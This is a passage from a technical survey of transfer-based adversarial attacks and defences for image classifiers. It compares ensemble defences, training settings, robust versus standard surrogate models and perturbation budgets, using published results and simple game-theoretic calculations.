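An older approach trains several networks together so that a perturbation that fools one is unlikely to fool the others. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by training each network on the others' weaknesses. Given training images of a dog and a truck, for example, it alters the truck image slightly until one network's internal features resemble those it computes for the dog. The picture still looks like a truck, but that network now tends to classify it as a dog. *DVERGE* then trains the other networks to label it "truck". Each network takes both roles in turn. Because each can keep weaknesses of its own, clean accuracy stays at about 91% on CIFAR-10.

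In a DVERGE ensemble of three small ResNets, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% for ADP, an earlier method that trains members to disagree about the wrong labels. Yang and colleagues then attacked whole ensembles with perturbations made on ordinary ensembles, using a budget of about 8/255, and counted an image as safe only if all 30 attacks on it failed. Accuracy was 65.0% for an eight-member DVERGE ensemble and 0% for an undefended one. An adversarially trained ensemble of the same size reached 74.9%, although its accuracy on clean images was only 79.4%.

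*TRS* (2021) approached the problem through the members' gradients. If two networks' gradients are at right angles, a small step that raises one network's loss has almost no effect on the other's. That holds only close to the image, and if the gradients change quickly, the same perturbation may still carry the image across both decision boundaries. TRS training therefore penalises both similar gradients and rough loss surfaces. For perturbations with an ℓ2 limit of ε, the underlying theory gives an upper bound on the probability of transfer between networks $F$ and $G$:

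$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{L_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta \varepsilon^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the two networks' average losses on clean images, and $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network gives to a wrong label. $B$ limits the length of the gradients, $S$ is the greatest cosine similarity between them, and β limits how quickly the gradients change. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive. Lowering either $S$ or β makes the denominator larger and the bound tighter.

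In Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the worst attack left DVERGE with only 33.4% accuracy and TRS with 30.1%, probably in part because half of the surrogates were defended models. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 59.6% and 66.7%, below the 68.8% of a single adversarially trained network. They also used the TRS penalties to push one network's gradients away from those of the public models. That network reached 49.9%, so training on the perturbations themselves was far more effective than trying to make the gradients differ.

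On CIFAR-100 their DVERGE ensemble, combined with adversarial training, had only 6.3% accuracy on clean images, which looks like a failed training run. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) reports good results for DVERGE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and weaker ones for ADP on CIFAR-100. Diversity may still have limits. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) argues from theory that ensemble members trained to differ as much as possible may fit perturbed images badly, and that members that fit them very well tend to become alike.

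### Learning rate and other training settings

A defender can also change how easily attacks transfer without using any adversarial images. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied four ordinary training settings:

- the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights;
- weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero;
- momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one;
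- the batch size, the number of images averaged for each update.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked at 8/255. The transferred attack used ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query-based attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. The table shows how the learning rate, 0.1 by default, affected a single network.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transferred attack | Under query-based attack |
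|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

A low learning rate helped against transferred attacks and hurt against query-based ones. Zimmer and Karame report the same conflict for weight decay and batch size, with low weight decay and large batches helping against transfer but hurting against queries. They report that lower momentum helps against both, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among networks trained on the full dataset, the lowest weight decay and the largest batch each gave about 26% or 27% accuracy under transferred attack, while changing momentum did almost nothing. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), an extended version of the paper with fuller results, reports 0% accuracy at every momentum from 0.8 to 0.95 and 3% or 4% at 0.99, the highest value. This does not fit the claim that lower momentum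 helps. Lower momentum did help ensembles whose members had each trained on a separate part of the data.

Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to the smoothness of the loss surface. Training with a low learning rate tends to produce a classifier whose loss surface bends sharply, even for small changes to the image. The target's gradient then points in a different direction from a typical surrogate's. The median cosine similarity with a default surrogate was about 0.25 at high learning rates and close to zero at low ones. But sharp bends also bring wrong labels closer to the image, where a query-based attack can find them.

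They support the first half of this with the TRS bound, but the support is weaker than it looks. In that bound, a rougher target has a larger β, which by itself raises the limit on transfer. The limit falls only if gradient similarity drops enough to compensate. The bound does not guarantee such a drop, though the experiments suggest it happened for these surrogates.

A search over 100 combinations of settings found some reasonable compromises. The best single network had an accuracy of 87% on clean images, 51% under transferred attack and 30% under query-based attack. Adversarial training was far more robust, with 86%, 69% and 68% on the same measures, but could take up to 40 GPU hours per model. Tuning helped little on ImageNet, where cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transferred attack from 11% to 20% but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

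Attackers can also tune how they train their surrogates. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that perturbations transferred best from surrogates taken well before the end of training, at every learning rate and batch size tried. A defender who picks unusual training settings to resist attacks from surrogates trained with default settings may lose much of the benefit once attackers stop using the defaults.

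### Attackers outside the threat model

PubDef's most doubtful assumption is that the attacker cannot train a surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined and well-funded attacker could assemble a training set, build a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defence. In the ablations, PubDef lost almost 32 points when the corruption-trained model was left out, and the worst attack then came from that missing group. A private surrogate trained in some new way could expose a similar gap.

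The attacker could also copy the defence. Yang and colleagues tested this on DVERGE by giving the attacker ensembles trained by the same method. Accuracy at a budget of about 8/255 fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for three members and from 65.0% to 32.0% for eight. PubDef's code and the models it trains against are public, but none of the 24 surrogates in its tests was a PubDef network, so how well it would resist attacks from a copy of itself is an open question.

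Training the surrogate on different data would probably weaken the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues mostly tested surrogates trained on the same public datasets as the target, which should favour the attacker. Zimmer and Karame's ensemble results support this. At the default learning rate, an ensemble of seven networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset had 0% accuracy under transferred attack. When each network was trained on a different seventh of the dataset instead, accuracy under attack rose to 63%, while clean accuracy fell from 96% to 86%. The surrogates had not been trained specifically on either arrangement, so the difference suggests that a target's training data strongly affects which attacks transfer to it.

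An attacker who lacks suitable labels can get them from the target. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes model extraction, in which the attacker collects unlabelled images, asks the target to classify them and trains a surrogate to give the same answers. Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that this can work even when the target returns only labels. Detectors that look for repeated queries on one image might also miss it, because the attacker can send a different ordinary photograph each time.

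A surrogate made this way may inherit some of the target's weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, trained 20 varied digit classifiers on labels from one teacher network. Afterwards, an attacker needed fewer distinct perturbations to fool 85% of the classifiers, although each one was about as easy to fool on its own as before. The researchers measured weaknesses that the classifiers shared with one another, not with the teacher, so the result is only indirect evidence about extraction. Sitawarin and colleagues rely on query limits to deal with extraction, and those limits would have to work over months of ordinary-looking use.

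Query-based attacks are a serious problem for PubDef on its own. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with 1,000 queries cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8% and the adversarially trained network's to 67.3%. Sitawarin and colleagues reply that owners should add a separate defence, and they tested one that adds random noise to each incoming image to make the attacker's feedback less reliable. With enough noise, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy under the same attack, and the adversarially trained network kept 78.9%. But the noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 88.9%, and reduced its lead over the adversarially trained network on those images from 10.8 points to 3.9.

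If PubDef's weights leak, an attacker can reduce its accuracy to 0% by running white-box PGD for enough steps, whereas an adversarially trained network would keep some of its robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend PubDef only where the owner can keep the weights secret. They warn that this rules out models installed on users' own devices, where attackers can recover the weights by reverse engineering.

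## Whether the attacker's surrogate should itself be robust

An attacker who computes a perturbation on a downloaded model must choose between a standard model and a robust one. Most of the evidence that adversarial training stops transferred attacks comes from standard surrogates, while the evidence that robust models are vulnerable to transfer from one another comes from robust surrogates, such as the four small networks that Awad and colleagues used against eight larger ones. A fair comparison has to change the surrogate while keeping the attacks, budget and targets the same.

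### Nine attacks on 181 models

The largest comparison of this kind is in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Lucas Fenaux, Christopher Srinivasa and Florian Kerschbaum. They took standard models from public repositories and defended ones from RobustBench, then dropped nine that did not work with every attack. Of the remaining 181 models, they used 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. They kept RobustBench's perturbation budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

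Four of their nine attacks were Admix, VNI-FGSM, LGV and OPS. The others were:

- PGN, which looks for flat regions of high loss;
- BIA and CDTP, which train a network to generate perturbations;
- SSAH, which tries to keep the perturbation hard to see;
- AutoAttack, which they ran on the surrogate instead of the target.

The three defended surrogates for each dataset were the least robust, the median and the most robust models under white-box AutoAttack. The table gives the targets' average drop in accuracy from their accuracy on clean images, in percentage points.

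| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, standard targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, standard targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.43 | 2.54 | 33.21 | 1.70 |
| Least robust defended | 14.72 | 7.15 | 5.36 | 3.41 |
| Median defended | 20.85 | 9.00 | 8.16 | 4.22 |
| Most robust defended | 22.23 | 8.27 | 7.75 | 4.38 |

On both datasets, attacks reduced accuracy most when the surrogate and target were both defended or both standard. Against defended targets, attacks from defended surrogates reduced accuracy by two to three and a half times as much as attacks from standard ones. Croce and colleagues had found little difference between standard and robust surrogates against robust CIFAR-10 models, but the difference is clear when more attacks and targets are tested.

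The averages understate what a competent attacker could do because they include attacks, such as SSAH and BIA, that barely worked on defended targets, whichever surrogate was used. With VNI-FGSM, defended CIFAR-10 targets lost 3.40 points to perturbations from standard surrogates and 17.19 points to those from the median defended surrogate.

The best attack also depended on the surrogate. From standard surrogates, OPS caused the largest loss on defended CIFAR-10 targets, 4.61 points. From the median defended surrogate, it caused a loss of 10.12 points, less than VNI-FGSM, PGN, Admix or even AutoAttack. This supports the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that methods refined on standard surrogates may suit robust ones poorly. An evaluator who tried all nine attacks from standard surrogates alone would have found a worst loss of 4.61 points instead of 17.19. On ImageNet, the worst loss rises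 from 3.67 points to 8.15 when the attacker can also use defended surrogates.

Defended targets were still much harder to fool than standard ones. The attack lowered their accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17.19 points, compared with 79.57 points for standard targets when it came from standard surrogates. The results support the view that adversarial training stops most transferred attacks, although fewer than tests with standard surrogates had suggested.

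### What a defender loses by disclosing a defence

An attacker can match the surrogate to the target only by knowing or guessing whether the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much a defender gives away by disclosing this. The attacker chooses a standard or a defended surrogate, and the defender chooses a standard or a defended target. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of attacked images that the target gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. The defender wants this number to be as low as possible. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs are:

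| Attacker's surrogate | Standard target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the attacker always used a standard surrogate, the defender would choose a defended target to keep the error rate down to 30.01%. The attacker would then switch to a defended surrogate, raising the error rate to 36.41%. The defender would respond by switching to a standard target, which has an error rate of 34.84% against that surrogate, and the attacker would return to a standard surrogate. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side has to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by switching.

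Let $q$ be the probability that the defender uses a standard target. The attacker is indifferent between the two surrogates when

$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) = 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q)$$

which gives $q = 6.40/29.72 \approx 0.215$. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker uses a standard surrogate. The defender is indifferent when

$$58.16\,p + 34.84\,(1-p) = 30.01\,p + 36.41\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 1.57/29.72 \approx 0.053$. At this equilibrium the defender runs a defended model about 78% of the time, the attacker uses a defended surrogate about 95% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%.

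A defender who has to announce which model they will use cannot randomise in secret. Announcing a standard model would lead to an error rate of 58.16%, so the defender announces a defended one. The error rate is then 36.41%, which is 0.34 percentage points higher than with secret randomisation.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both datasets. The defender lost nothing from disclosure in seven of the 18 cases and between 0.02 and 1.04 points in the other eleven. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the defender lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. They conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, which is true in their game, but the loss is very small. The attacker already expects a defended model most of the time, so learning that the target is defended changes little.

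Most of the cost on ImageNet comes from ordinary mistakes. The standard targets got 24.22% of clean images wrong and the defended ones 28.34%. Subtracting these rates from the VNI-FGSM payoffs leaves only the damage done by the attack:

| Attacker's surrogate | Standard target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Defended | 10.62 | 8.07 |

After this subtraction, the defended target does better against either surrogate, so the defender has no reason to randomise and loses nothing by disclosing the defence. The subtraction also removes the loss from disclosure for four of the other five ImageNet attacks that had one, and leaves a loss of about 0.04 points for AutoAttack. An operator may well care about total errors, which Fenaux and colleagues counted, but then occasionally using a standard model mainly improves accuracy on clean images and has little to do with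 confusing the attacker.

### The same architecture as a standard and a robust surrogate

The third experiment by Djilani and colleagues controls for the surrogate's architecture by using a standard and a robust version of WideResNet-101-2 for attacks that need one surrogate. The budget was 4/255, and the targets were a standard ResNet-50 and four robust models from RobustBench. The table gives success rates for six of the eleven attacks against the standard target and Swin-L, the highest-ranked of the robust targets.

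| Attack | ResNet-50, standard surrogate | ResNet-50, robust surrogate | Swin-L, standard surrogate | Swin-L, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62% | 15.96% | 0.51% | 8.94% |
| DI-FGSM | 65.95% | 15.28% | 0.88% | 8.72% |
| GHOST | 49.36% | 17.95% | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| LGV | 87.39% | 81.34% | 1.10% | 1.57% |
| BASES (with queries) | 81.08% | 17.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| TREMBA (with queries) | 89.56% | 67.54% | 1.25% | 4.40% |

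Averaged over all eleven attacks, switching to robust surrogates lowered success against the standard target by 35.19 percentage points and raised it against the robust targets by 6.42 points. For MI-FGSM, one of the oldest attacks in the comparison, changing only the surrogate's training raised the share of images that fooled Swin-L from about one in 200 to about one in 11.

The BASES result is harder to interpret because the number of surrogates also changed. Djilani and colleagues gave BASES ten standard surrogates in one case and two robust ones in the other. One of the robust surrogates was a Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L trained by the same research group, and this close relationship may partly explain the 12.55% success rate.

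The experiment also helps explain the leaderboard model that mixes a robust Swin-L with a standard ConvNeXt V2. All eleven attacks fooled this combined model more often than they fooled Swin-L alone when the surrogates were standard, but eight of the eleven fooled it less often when the surrogates were robust. With robust surrogates, MI-FGSM, for example, succeeded on 7.59% of images against the combined model and 8.94% against Swin-L. This fits Djilani and colleagues' suspicion about the standard half, and suggests that perturbations from robust surrogates mainly fool the robust half. Which model is safer therefore depends on the attacker's surrogate, and an operator who tested only with standard surrogates would miss the combined model's advantage against most attacks from robust ones.

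An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust can use the two averages to decide. If $r$ is the probability that it is, a robust surrogate gives the higher expected success rate when

$$6.42\,r > 35.19\,(1-r)$$

or when $r$ is above about 0.85. The payoffs for VNI-FGSM in the game by Fenaux and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.78. (This equals the defender's equilibrium probability of using a defended model, since that probability is the one that makes the attacker indifferent.) An attacker who thinks that most companies deploy ordinary classifiers should therefore start with a standard surrogate, even though it is a poor choice against a robust target. The calculation assumes that fooling either kind of target is worth the same and that the attacker gets only one attempt.

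### Why a robust surrogate does not help LGV

LGV was the strongest single-surrogate attack on the standard ResNet-50, and its results hardly changed when the surrogate was robust. It lost about 6 points against the ResNet-50 and gained less than half a point against Swin-L.

The likely reason is that LGV retrains the surrogate before attacking it. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of the retrained networks with AutoAttack, and all had a robust accuracy of 0%. They also tested ten networks produced by GHOST, which alters the surrogate without retraining it. These kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%, and using the robust surrogate improved GHOST's result against Swin-L by 7.6 points.

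Fenaux and colleagues saw the same behaviour on CIFAR-10 and also suspected that the retraining caused it. LGV lowered the accuracy of standard targets by 89.50 points when it started from the most robust surrogate, nearly as much as the 92.45 points when it started from standard surrogates. No other attack from the most robust surrogate lowered their accuracy by more than 26.80 points. Against defended targets, LGV lowered accuracy by only 3.80 points from the most robust surrogate, compared with 9.28 points from the least robust one.

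The AutoAttack check shows directly that retraining removes the surrogate's robustness. It is reasonable to infer that this loss also explains the poor transfer to robust targets. Continuing adversarial training during LGV's retraining would test that inference.

LGV also distorts the averages in the experiment by Fenaux and colleagues. Across all nine attacks, the median defended surrogate lowered the accuracy of standard CIFAR-10 targets by 20.85 points, but without LGV the drop was only 12.7 points. On ImageNet, the drop was 8.16 points with LGV included and 5.3 without it. A surrogate that stays robust is therefore an even worse choice against a standard target than the averages suggest.

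### How robust the surrogate should be

Every robust surrogate in these two experiments came from the RobustBench leaderboard, whose models were trained to resist large perturbations. Weaker adversarial training has a different effect. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used ResNet-50 surrogates trained with different limits on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, from 0 (a standard network) to 5.

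These limits are small for an image with 150,528 values. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly, would change each value by about a fifteenth of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual ImageNet budget allows every value to change by 4 levels, which gives a perturbation of length 6.1.

Springer and colleagues mainly studied targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target gives the image a wrong label chosen in advance. These transfer much less easily than attacks that accept any wrong label. The researchers chose 1,000 images, assigned each a random wrong class, and ran 300 steps of an attack that combines momentum, random transformations and blurred gradients. The table gives success rates against some of the standard targets at a budget of 16/255, using the loss function, of the three they tried, that worked best with a standard surrogate.

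| Target | Standard surrogate | Training limit 0.1 | Training limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For every convolutional target, success peaked at a training limit of about 0.1 and then declined. The two transformers in the table, ViT and CLIP, were more vulnerable at a limit of 1. Targeted attacks from the standard surrogate had almost never worked on them, but a small amount of adversarial training for the surrogate made such attacks possible. Springer and colleagues found that slight robustness also helped attacks that accept any wrong label. They suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that many standard networks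 share, while a very robust one ignores some of the features that standard networks use.

Springer and colleagues also attacked five networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3. Perturbations from the standard surrogate did not transfer to these networks, even though the attack budgets exceeded that limit. Attack success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. A surrogate trained with a limit of 0.1, though a good choice against standard convolutional networks, is therefore far from the best choice against robust ones.

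This also explains why Fenaux and colleagues and Djilani and colleagues found robust surrogates much worse than standard ones against standard targets, while Springer and colleagues found slightly robust surrogates much better. The leaderboard's ImageNet models were trained for budgets around 4/255, which allow longer perturbations than the largest training limit Springer and colleagues tried, so these models are probably well past the peak in transferability.

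Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied why transfer success rises and then falls as the surrogate is made more robust. They attacked standard targets, using ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They argue that adversarial training smooths the surrogate's loss surface, which helps transfer, but also turns the surrogate's gradients away from those of standard targets, which hurts transfer.

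They measure smoothness by $\sigma$, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. A small $\sigma$ means that the gradient changes slowly as the image changes. If the clean image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the first-order term vanishes and the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y) - L(f(x), y) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

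Adversarial training penalises this increase, so it pushes $\sigma$ down, and more strongly at a larger training limit ε. Zhang and colleagues found that $\sigma$ fell steeply at small limits and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept declining. They conjecture, based on correlations, that the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at small limits, but that little smoothness is left to gain at large ones. The best limit varied with the dataset and the attack budget, so no single value is correct for every attack.

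Their results also suggest that, against standard targets, another way of smoothing the surrogate works better than making it slightly robust. The best alternative they tried combined sharpness-aware minimisation with Jacobian regularisation. The first trains the network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly, and the second penalises outputs that respond strongly to small changes in the pixels. The table gives the average success rate of PGD against four standard targets per dataset, counting any wrong label as a success.

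| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 81.1% | 11.3% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial | 57.0% | 86.9% | 16.6% | 58.1% |
| Both smoothing methods | 81.0% | 98.4% | 33.0% | 77.3% |

Adversarial training helped a lot on ImageNette at 8/255, but only slightly at 4/255 on either dataset. The combined method helped in all four cases. An attacker who is targeting a standard model and has enough data and computation to train a surrogate would therefore do better to smooth the surrogate directly.

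Among surrogates that had a defence, the more robust ones were not clearly better for attacking robust targets. Fenaux and colleagues took surrogates from across the CIFAR-10 robustness ranking and found that the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of attacks made with it lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for each of the nine attacks. None of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require a magnitude above about 0.63 with only ten surrogates.

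The lack of a clear trend is compatible with the rising curve that Springer and colleagues found, because their range of surrogates began with a standard network. Attack success may rise steeply as a surrogate goes from standard to clearly robust, then level off. Defended CIFAR-10 targets fit this pattern, losing an average of 2.54 points to standard surrogates, 7.15 to the least robust defended surrogate, 9.00 to the median one and 8.27 to the most robust.

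The RobustBench leaderboard models also differ in architecture, data and augmentation, whereas Springer and colleagues kept the surrogate's architecture fixed and varied only the training limit. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation alone can make a surrogate much worse. With the heaviest use of CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, attack success against a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 fell from 54.3% to 13.5% at 4/255. If augmentation has a similar effect on transfer to robust targets, it could hide a real benefit of robustness in the ranking.

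### Robust targets in the attack benchmarks

Large benchmarks have mostly compared transfer attacks by their success on standard models. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, implemented 30 such attacks and averaged their success on ImageNet over 17 targets, 14 of them standard, so an attack could rank near the top while almost never fooling a robust model. Their main comparison also used a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

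A separate experiment in the benchmark is more useful for this question. Zheng and colleagues tested standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, attacking each model with perturbations made on each of the others. The perturbation budget was 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or just under 8/255. Perturbations transferred mostly between models with the same kind of training, and the trends were similar across six attacks.

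Matching the target's training often mattered more than matching its architecture. With DI-FGSM, the best surrogate for the robust ResNet-50 was the robust ConvNeXt-B, even though the standard ResNet-50 shared the target's architecture. Similarly, the standard Swin-B was the best surrogate for the standard ConvNeXt-B, ahead of the robust ConvNeXt-B. The standard ResNet-50 was an exception as a target, since perturbations from all the other models transferred well to it. Djilani and colleagues' figure of 35 points should therefore be treated with caution, because a standard ResNet-50 was their only undefended target. A robust surrogate might do even worse against other standard models.

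*TransferBench* covers attacks that use several surrogates and then query the target a few times to refine the perturbation. Its 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use different combinations of surrogates and targets, including robust targets. Existing methods did not carry over well to the harder settings, and they did little or no better than simpler attacks that made no queries. An attacker who starts with unsuitable surrogates therefore cannot count on a few queries to compensate. Djilani and colleagues' tests of BASES also support this, since BASES could query the target in both tests but still did about ten times better against Swin-L with robust surrogates.

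### Covering an unknown target

An ensemble with both standard and robust members looks like the obvious answer for an attacker who doesn't know what the target is. The attacker would look for one perturbation that raises a weighted sum of their losses:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; w\,L\big(f_{\text{std}}(x'), y\big) + (1-w)\,L\big(f_{\text{rob}}(x'), y\big)$$

None of these experiments establishes how well a mixture of surrogates works. Djilani and colleagues gave BASES and TREMBA either standard surrogates or robust ones. Springer and colleagues expected ensembles of slightly robust surrogates to help but did not build any. The poor results in *TransferBench* are a reason not to assume that an ensemble will generalise, but they do not rule out a well-chosen mixture.

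An attacker who combines a standard and a robust surrogate will probably have to trade some success against one kind of target for success against the other, since a perturbation limit of 4/255 leaves little room to optimize for both. Each pixel value can move in only one direction, so where the two surrogates' gradients have opposite signs, the perturbation can follow only one of them. The surrogates' weights are also hard to set. Robust networks usually have smaller gradients than standard ones, so with equal weights the standard surrogate would largely determine the perturbation. Rescaling the gradients could correct this, but the attack would lose some success against standard targets.

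An attacker who can submit the same photograph twice can avoid the compromise by computing one perturbation on a standard surrogate and another on a robust one. With MI-FGSM and the standard and robust versions of WideResNet-101-2, one or both images would fool the standard ResNet-50 at least 51.62% of the time and Swin-L at least 8.94% of the time. Two submissions are unlikely to trigger a query limit.

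## How perturbation size and the counting of successes change the result

Papers disagree about robust targets partly because some test with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and others with 16/255, and because they count successes differently. Djilani and colleagues reviewed the experiments behind ten theories of why perturbations transfer and judged the budget strict enough in only two.

### Why a larger budget makes up for a poor surrogate

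Suppose an attacker takes one FGSM step on a surrogate whose gradient is $g_s$, and the target's gradient on the same image is $g_t$. To first order, the target's loss changes by

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i} = \varepsilon\, a\, \|g_t\|_1$$

where $a$ lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 if the surrogate gives the right sign for every pixel value, as in a white-box attack. If all the entries of $g_t$ have the same size and the surrogate gets 62.5% of the signs right, $a$ is 0.625 − 0.375, or 0.25.

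The damage depends on the product of $a$ and ε. A transferred attack with $a = 0.25$ and a budget of 16/255 therefore raises the loss about as much as a white-box attack at 4/255. The approximation is rough over such a large step, but it shows why a test at 16/255 is a poor measure of how well the surrogate matches the target. It also shows that, at 16/255, even a poorly matched surrogate can do as much damage to a robust model trained at 4/255 as the white-box attacks that the model was trained to resist.

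### The same attacks at two budgets

Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on standard models before testing robust ones. They computed perturbations on a surrogate model, a standard ResNet-50, using plain PGD and six specialised transfer attacks, and tested them on a standard ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. Of the six specialised attacks, FAP perturbs selected frequencies, P2FA and BFA disturb the network's internal features, AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack, MEF searches for flat regions of high loss, and OPS averages over many random transformations. The table gives the average success rate on the three targets.

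| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

OPS's success rate dropped by four-fifths when the perturbation budget fell from 16/255 to 4/255. The smaller budget also changed the ranking of the attacks. BFA fell from second to fourth, and P2FA no longer outperformed FAP.

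The attacks still worked on the surrogate at the smaller budget, so the loss was almost entirely in transfer. OPS fooled the surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 96.4% of images at 4/255, compared with 99.8% at 16/255, and none of the other attacks fell below 94%. The targeted results are harder to interpret because some attacks failed on the surrogate too. AWT produced the chosen label on only 13.6% of images there, and BFA on 27.0%. OPS produced it on all of them, so its 11.7% is a fair measure of targeted transfer.

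Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that many successes at 16/255 come from general damage to the image, which could make any classifier less accurate, rather than from weaknesses that the models share. But PGD had the same budget and fooled the three targets on only 6.2% of images, so size alone does not make a perturbation confuse a standard classifier, and its pattern matters a great deal. A better control would add random patterns of the same size and similar texture to the images and subtract the errors they cause.

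### Larger budgets against robust targets

When Djilani and colleagues raised the perturbation budget against their adversarially trained ResNet-50, its robustness did not collapse. Even at very large budgets, the only attack with a success rate above 30% was TREMBA, which also queries the target.

The perturbation budget is missing from their tables on longer attacks, but it was probably 16/255, because the success rates are far higher than those at 4/255 and TREMBA alone is above 30%. The table below compares some of these rates with the ones at 4/255.

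| Attack | Standard ResNet-50, 4/255 | Standard ResNet-50, larger budget | Robust ResNet-50, 4/255 | Robust ResNet-50, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77% | 88.79% | 1.53% | 10.52% |
| TI-FGSM | 43.59% | 83.53% | 2.30% | 15.61% |
| UAP | 8.89% | 70.87% | 0.98% | 9.93% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 99.66% | 1.33% | 15.16% |
| BASES (with queries) | 81.08% | 99.56% | 2.83% | 13.76% |
| TREMBA (with queries) | 89.56% | 99.84% | 3.56% | 32.67% |

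With the larger perturbation limit, most success rates on the robust network were five to eleven times as high, but still low. Extra computation raised success rates much less. Running MI-FGSM for five times as many steps raised its rate on the robust network from 10.52% to 12.67%, and doubling TREMBA's queries raised its rate from 32.67% to 37.79%.

UAP adds the same pattern to every photograph, so it cannot exploit anything particular to one image. Yet at the larger budget it did almost as well as MI-FGSM on the robust network, so much of MI-FGSM's 10.52% may be due to general damage of the kind Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe. On the standard network, MI-FGSM still led UAP by 18 points.

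The perturbation budget affects transfer to robust targets much more when the surrogate is also robust. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues transferred PGD attacks between four RobustBench classifiers, the average success rate rose from 5.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 37.2% at 16/255. White-box attacks also became stronger, but transfer success divided by white-box success still rose from an average of 0.18 to about 0.43.

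The larger budget also weakens the conclusion that clever attack design adds little once models share weaknesses. That conclusion was based on results at 4/255, where OPS transferred between robust models no better than PGD. At 16/255, OPS averaged 48.5%, eleven points more than PGD, although it was still weaker than PGD on every surrogate itself. Attack design seems to help against robust models when the perturbation budget is large enough.

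### Three ways to score the same test

Suppose a robust classifier gets 35 of 100 images wrong before an attack and 40 wrong after it, and a standard classifier gets 20 wrong before and 36 wrong after. Suppose also that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The two results can be scored in three ways:

| What counts as a success | Robust classifier | Standard classifier |
|---|---|---|
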